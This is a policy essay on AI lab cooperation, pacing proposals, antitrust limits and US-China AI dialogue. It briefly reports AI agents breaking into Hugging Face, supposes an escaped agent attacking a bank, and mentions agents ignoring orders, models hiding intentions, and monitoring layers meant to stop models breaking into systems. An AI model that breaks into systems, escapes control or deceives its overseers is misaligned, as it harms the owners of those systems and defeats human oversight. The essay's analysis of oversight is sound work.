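Each company found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70 percent of questions in one test of factual accuracy. They made fewer false statements as a result, but gave fewer useful answers than OpenAI's reasoning models. The Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when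 a user's request conflicted with them, but were less good at resisting some attempts to get around their safeguards.

The companies exchanged access and test results, but no weights, training methods or unreleased models. Each gave up little, because a competitor could already buy access to the same models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so the tests covered older models. An outside check like this can still find problems that a developer's own staff have missed, much as the British measurement in Moscow settled doubts about the Soviet tokamak.

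Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had used its coding tools in breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing products. It promised to keep access open for safety tests and comparisons. OpenAI could still examine Claude for dangers but not use it to work faster, as the rivalry effect predicts.

Competitors may find it easier to let somebody else do the testing, just as members of research ventures tended to hire an outside organisation when they competed in the same market. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published proposals for AI rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found the proposals remarkably similar, and quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as writing that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing.

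### Warnings about attackers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse or steal models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

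A company that reports a new way to defeat safeguards may lose the small advantage of being the only one protected. In return, it can expect similar warnings from other members. It also benefits if criminals can't switch to a less protected model, since an attack using any company's model could bring stricter rules for all. The agreement does not require members to share the methods that make their models more capable. Members exchange information privately, so outsiders cannot tell how much they share or whether any of them withhold information.

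A common opponent seems to make sharing easier. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum about Chinese developers distilling their models. This fits Snidal's argument about a third competitor, since all three companies are protecting their lead over the Chinese developers. They are also cooperating against outsiders whose customers might have gained from a cheaper model.

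### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It withheld the model from general sale and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them. The first partners included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, banks and security firms. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

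Anthropic was therefore giving some of its competitors access to a powerful model. But Google and Amazon had also invested in Anthropic, and all four companies supplied software or hardware that much of the world depended on. The partners could use Mythos without receiving its weights or learning how Anthropic had trained it. Self-interest is enough to explain the project, since Anthropic gained safer software, experience with customers, and publicity for a model that nobody else could match.

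OpenAI's response is harder to interpret. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, which models how a warning can suggest that a company is ahead, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded a programme, running since February, that gave trusted security professionals access to its models. Ding points out that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI might have expanded the programme anyway, and defenders needed such tools regardless of who supplied them.

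Ding has clearer evidence that news of progress can redirect a rival's research. OpenAI reported that it had started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The episode shows how quickly a company can act on rumours, though these did not involve a safety warning.

### Promises about speed

Companies have been more careful about promising to hold back. OpenAI made an unusually strong promise in its 2018 charter that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified, and OpenAI has never announced that one did.

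In its safety framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. This policy resembles a strategy of cooperating as long as others do, and it could deter a rival that wants OpenAI to stay cautious from releasing such a system. But one careless company could give every other company with a similar rule a reason to loosen its requirements.

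Altman said OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of competing companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. It does not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

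On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter. According to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

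The signers say no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but companies in a stag hunt would sign the same statement, because they too would want proof that the others had slowed down before slowing down themselves. A company gives up nothing by signing, so the statement isn't evidence of how much any of them would give up.

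In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Later that month, on 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

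- Companies monitor what their models can do and how they behave during training and use, and ensure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. Gan notes that it contains no penalties and doesn't address the speed of development, so it fails to slow the race in his model. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility". Outside audits could still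 help with restraint later if auditors learned to verify the speed of a company's development as well as its safety.

Anthropic then slowed part of its own work. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on making models more capable. The company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. It also wants other companies to slow down, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic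 has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay that erases much of one company's lead may barely slow the field, since its competitors can keep working.

### Cooperation or protection

The best evidence that some of this is real cooperation is that companies have made sacrifices they could have avoided. OpenAI and Anthropic each let a competitor publish unflattering results about its models. Anthropic gave up weeks of training and the work of scarce engineers. Amodei has also proposed rules that would make cheating harder. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the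 whole frontier. Outside evaluators with that access could shorten the monitoring lag.

Critics think Anthropic is protecting its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader gains if everyone slows down while it is ahead. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had already doubted Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated slowdown, telling Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". If Congress turned the accord's four layers into law, large companies could also afford the auditors and committees more easily than a new competitor.

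Self-interested cooperation requires each party to gain, so whether a leader profits from a slowdown matters less than whether its rivals also gain and whether the slowdown comes at outsiders' expense. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, which is hard to explain if a slowdown would help only Anthropic. But their praise is weak evidence, because neither man's company had to match a delay for him to give it.

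Anthropic's delay also benefits the company itself, because better security makes it harder for a competitor to steal the next model and a reputation for caution may attract customers and staff. So far the delay is one company's decision, and it becomes cooperation only if others respond to it. When Anthropic temporarily changed its pace on earlier occasions, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of occasional decisions to slow down. The theory supports his standard, since rivals can reward restraint only if they can see it and expect it to last.

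### What competition law allows

A company can delay its own model without breaking antitrust law, but an agreement among competitors to delay together could be illegal. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and courts condemn some of them, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they had good effects. A promise by rival companies not to train larger models could look like a limit on output.

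Companies can't rely on a good motive as a defense either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition among engineers would lead to unsafe buildings. The society could ask for different laws, but it could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down would probably want to make a very similar argument.

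Two cases against carmakers show why regulators are suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the American government accused the largest manufacturers of using an agreement to share pollution-control patents as cover for delaying the equipment, and the companies settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. The three companies had met to discuss technical standards, as the signers of the White House accord have promised to do.

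Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint research and safety standards against any harm to competition. American regulators said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law. Testing a rival's released models does not reveal its future prices or plans. But Bloomberg reported that doubts about antitrust law were limiting what companies shared about distillation, much as Felstead feared they would limit safety work in general.

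*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause certain work and notify other developers, who would pause related work until everyone had adequate precautions. According to the paper, letting each company decide for itself whether to pause would carry less legal risk, but would give rivals less reason to trust one another. A binding contract would be more reliable but much easier to challenge in court.

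Companies can avoid that conflict by asking the government to act. American law generally protects competitors who jointly lobby for a rule, even one that would restrict competition, so they can call for a common speed limit they might not be allowed to agree on privately. Congress could impose the limit or exempt an agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve certain voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies that follow them a legal defence. Signing the White House accord does not by itself give a company that defence.

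## What the United States and China share on AI

If Congress limited how fast American companies could develop AI, the law would not bind their Chinese competitors, so restraining the whole field would require the two governments to cooperate. American and Chinese scientists write many AI papers together, but the governments' science agreement does not cover AI. Neither government has announced any exchange of models or training methods between state programmes. In 2026, however, the two governments resumed official talks about AI and agreed to warn each other of accidents.

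### Papers written together

Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2023) found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. No other pair of countries produced even half as many. But the number grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest growth of the period.

A later count suggests that research collaboration between the two countries has continued but grown more slowly than the field. In *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*, WIRED (2026) examined papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers (2.7 percent) had authors from institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 percent) the year before.

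*China and the U.S. Produce More Impactful AI Research When Collaborating Together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) traced more than 350,000 AI scientists through 5 million papers. Most of the scientists who moved to either country came from the other, and they often kept working with colleagues in the country they had left. Joint papers also had more impact than similar papers that either country produced without the other, though this may be partly because the best researchers find foreign partners most easily.

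Scientists can write these papers despite American export controls, which generally do not cover published research. A joint paper also gives a rival state little it could not read anyway once the paper is published. But the coauthors learn unwritten know-how from each other, as the engineers in the steel minimills did, and governments find this know-how much harder to control.

### What investigations did to collaboration

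In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ended in February 2022. Also in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, began investigating scientists for undisclosed foreign ties.

*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. It compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the NIH investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when the measure accounted for each paper's impact. The decline was larger in fields that had depended more on NIH money and on Chinese partners. The comparison helps rule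 out causes that affected all international work, but the pandemic may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

Chinese scientists were also harmed. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) found that the average quality of publications fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. These researchers turned to coauthors from elsewhere and did more basic research. The drop in quality was larger for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated.

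Tension also changed where students went and whose work scientists used. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reports that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. Those who attended became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Scientists in China cited American research much less, but their average productivity did not fall. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent.

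Fear probably explains part of this. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. The most worried scientists may have been the most likely to answer.

By Flynn and colleagues' measure, the United States lost more productivity than China did, so even a government that cared only about relative gains would have had reason to regret the result. But the investigations were meant to stop theft, and the amount of theft they prevented cannot be measured from publication records. These studies also cover science in general or medicine rather than AI, where many leading researchers work for companies and don't need federal grants.

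### A science agreement without AI

The United States and China signed an agreement on science and technology in 1979. It lapsed in August 2024, and they renewed it that December for five years. The new version covers only basic research between government bodies and adds rules on researchers' safety and data sharing. American officials said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, including AI.

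Like many companies, the United States and China share research that is far from commercial or military use but withhold their most valuable technology. Leaving that technology out also makes the agreement easier to keep, because scientists who study earthquakes or influenza have little to share that could shift the balance of power.

The two countries' own AI programmes have even less in common. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build the Genesis Mission, an AI platform for science, from the supercomputers and data of its national laboratories. Under its 2017 national plan, China aims to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each government treats its programme as a way to get ahead of the other.

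### What the governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese delegations held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue regularly after that.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the subject. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. But in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, American specialists called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

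In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two sides had agreed to keep talking and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry then announced that the governments had held the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), though they had held AI dialogues before outside those consultations.

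The proposal became an agreement when Xi visited Washington later that week. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and an agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced nearly the same terms, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

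Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be allowed to start major military actions without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Before the meeting, he had said that the two countries would exchange methods of testing AI, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that both sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

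| Subject | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreed, with one round held in September and the next due in November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in principle, with no public rules for its use |
| Exchange of testing methods | Announced by Bessent as a subject for the dialogue |
| Human involvement in major military action | Agreed by the two leaders, according to Bessent |
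| Memorandum on military crises | Promised "as soon as possible" |

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel, but it is still far from working. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the next dialogue as planned for that month. It suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

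### Chips, theft and containment

The American government restricts what China can buy while talking about safety. It began broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has changed them many times since. In November 2026 the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence was Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

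American officials also fear that Chinese companies will take AI technology they cannot buy. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing the company's AI secrets for China's benefit. The next month Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which the developers could use to train their own models. A government that suspects theft will hesitate to let its experts explain how American models work, although neither case shows that a Chinese official would misuse a conversation about safety.

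Chinese officials also have reasons for doubt. At the Geneva talks in 2024, they protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the 2026 talks, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted a dialogue because it feared China was gaining the advantage, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. Washington has since tightened them. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the United States, which already limits China's access to chips, would also like to use safety rules to slow Chinese research.

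China has also become less willing to depend on the United States. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because they were developing their own. The companies are giving up computing power now to avoid relying on a supplier that could cut them off later. A state concerned with relative gains will similarly refuse a profitable exchange that leaves it vulnerable.

The two governments also disagree about who should set the rules. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with the United States. At the November summit, Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*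 (2026). An arrangement in which the two countries only pass warnings to each other avoids this dispute.

### Which safety research rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the danger of working with a rival depends on the kind of research. They ask whether the work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They apply these tests to verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations, and conclude that verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

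Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it, ideally without seeing the model or its data. Research on verification does little to make models more capable. Both countries also need to understand the method, since neither would trust a measuring device that only the other could inspect. Installing the device is riskier, because equipment in a rival's data centre could be used for spying or sabotage. The two countries could therefore design the device together and test it jointly on unimportant machines long before either allowed it near its best ones.

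Protocols are agreed procedures, such as when to halt a dangerous test or what to report after an accident. They can be written without mentioning any particular model. If one side learns how the other shuts down a runaway agent, it might look for a way around that procedure, but general rules reveal little that would help it do so.

Shared infrastructure is harder to make safe. If American and Chinese researchers ran tests on the same computers, each side might gain access to the other's software. A joint facility with powerful chips would also weaken export controls.

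Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, differ widely in how risky they are to share. A test that shows whether a model hides its intentions could benefit both governments and would have little military use. A good test of whether a model can break into computer networks is more dangerous to share, because developers can use the same exercises to train a model to do it. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may require a list of the most important steps, which governments want to keep secret. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is therefore riskier than the incident channel, unless the officials confine it to general methods and leave out the most sensitive questions.

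Even sharing safety research could help a rival's military. Generals may be reluctant to use an AI agent that sometimes ignores orders, so a method that makes agents more obedient could also make them better weapons. This is a reason not to share the most effective methods for controlling models, which are also the most useful for preventing accidents. The objection is much weaker for research on verification.

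Neither side gains much by withholding the methods that pass these tests. A steel mill could undersell a rival that lacked its technique, but a country doesn't become safer when its rival's AI fails. If a shared method prevents an accident that would have crossed the border, the country that shared it benefits even if it receives nothing in return. Sharing then doesn't require repeated exchange or trust that the other side will reciprocate.

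### Warning a rival without trusting it

The same reasoning supports incident alerts. Suppose that an AI agent escapes from an American company and attacks a Chinese bank. If the United States says nothing, there is a 10 percent chance that China will mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate, which would be a loss of 50 for the United States. If the United States sends a warning and China believes it, the chance falls to 4 percent, which reduces the expected American loss by 3. If embarrassment and lost secrets reduce that benefit by 1, the United States still gains 2 by sending the warning, whatever China does in similar cases. With these invented numbers, the situation is a game of harmony.

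The sender doesn't have to trust the receiver, but the receiver has to be likely enough to believe the warning. In the example, the United States gains by warning only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that Beijing will believe the message. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so Beijing would have good reason to be sceptical. Washington could add details that Beijing can check, such as which addresses the agent is using and how to block it. But each detail may also reveal something about American systems, which would give Washington less reason to send the warning.

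In an emergency, the United States and China may not believe messages sent through a channel they have never used. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Regular messages about minor incidents would let each side learn how reliable the other's reports are. Existing lines between the two militaries have failed because the two sides lacked such a habit. When American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

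Some warnings would put the sender at a much greater disadvantage. In Ding's model of safety warnings, a confidential channel helps because it keeps the news from the laboratory's rival, but a channel between Washington and Beijing would deliver the news to the rival. If an American company found that its unreleased model could disable power grids, China would learn from an alert both about the danger and about how far the company had got. The channel is therefore likely to work best for accidents that have already crossed a border, which the other side would probably notice anyway, and worst for dangers still inside a laboratory.

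Each government would also struggle to punish the other for staying silent about such dangers, because it cannot know which warnings it never received. A rule requiring alerts only for visible incidents would be less ambitious, but each side could see whether the other followed it.

Disputes over other matters could also end the AI talks. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States had sold weapons to Taiwan. The AI talks take place within the trade consultations, so officials expect to meet again, and each side would put more than AI at risk by walking out. But a trade dispute could then end the AI talks too. At the September summit, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the same article, Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis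 on working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship more durable. An incident channel could survive more easily if technical staff ran it separately from the trade talks.

### Promises that are hard to check

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is weaker than the alert agreement because neither side can check whether the other is keeping it, since an outside observer cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose a target. A country that secretly gave up human control might also gain an advantage, because its weapons could react faster. The promise is therefore likely to hold only where each side prefers human control whatever the other does. That preference is plausible for nuclear weapons, which no leader would lightly hand over to a machine, but much less so for defences against drone swarms. Bessent also left the limit unclear, speaking first of "any military decisions"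 and then of "major" operations.

A joint slowdown would be harder still. The list China published in September includes no limit on the speed of AI development, and Bessent insists on keeping the American lead, which weighs against a slowdown. Even if both governments feared a shared disaster enough to prefer a pause, each would need to detect cheating before the other could build a decisive lead.

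Export controls can slow a Chinese developer that secretly resumes training, which gives the United States more time to respond. But when Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centres, the data centres' owners can see how much computing power they use, while companies that move to Chinese chips at home are harder for Americans to monitor. The latest restrictions may therefore lengthen the monitoring lag even as they protect the American lead, which makes joint research on verification more valuable to both governments.
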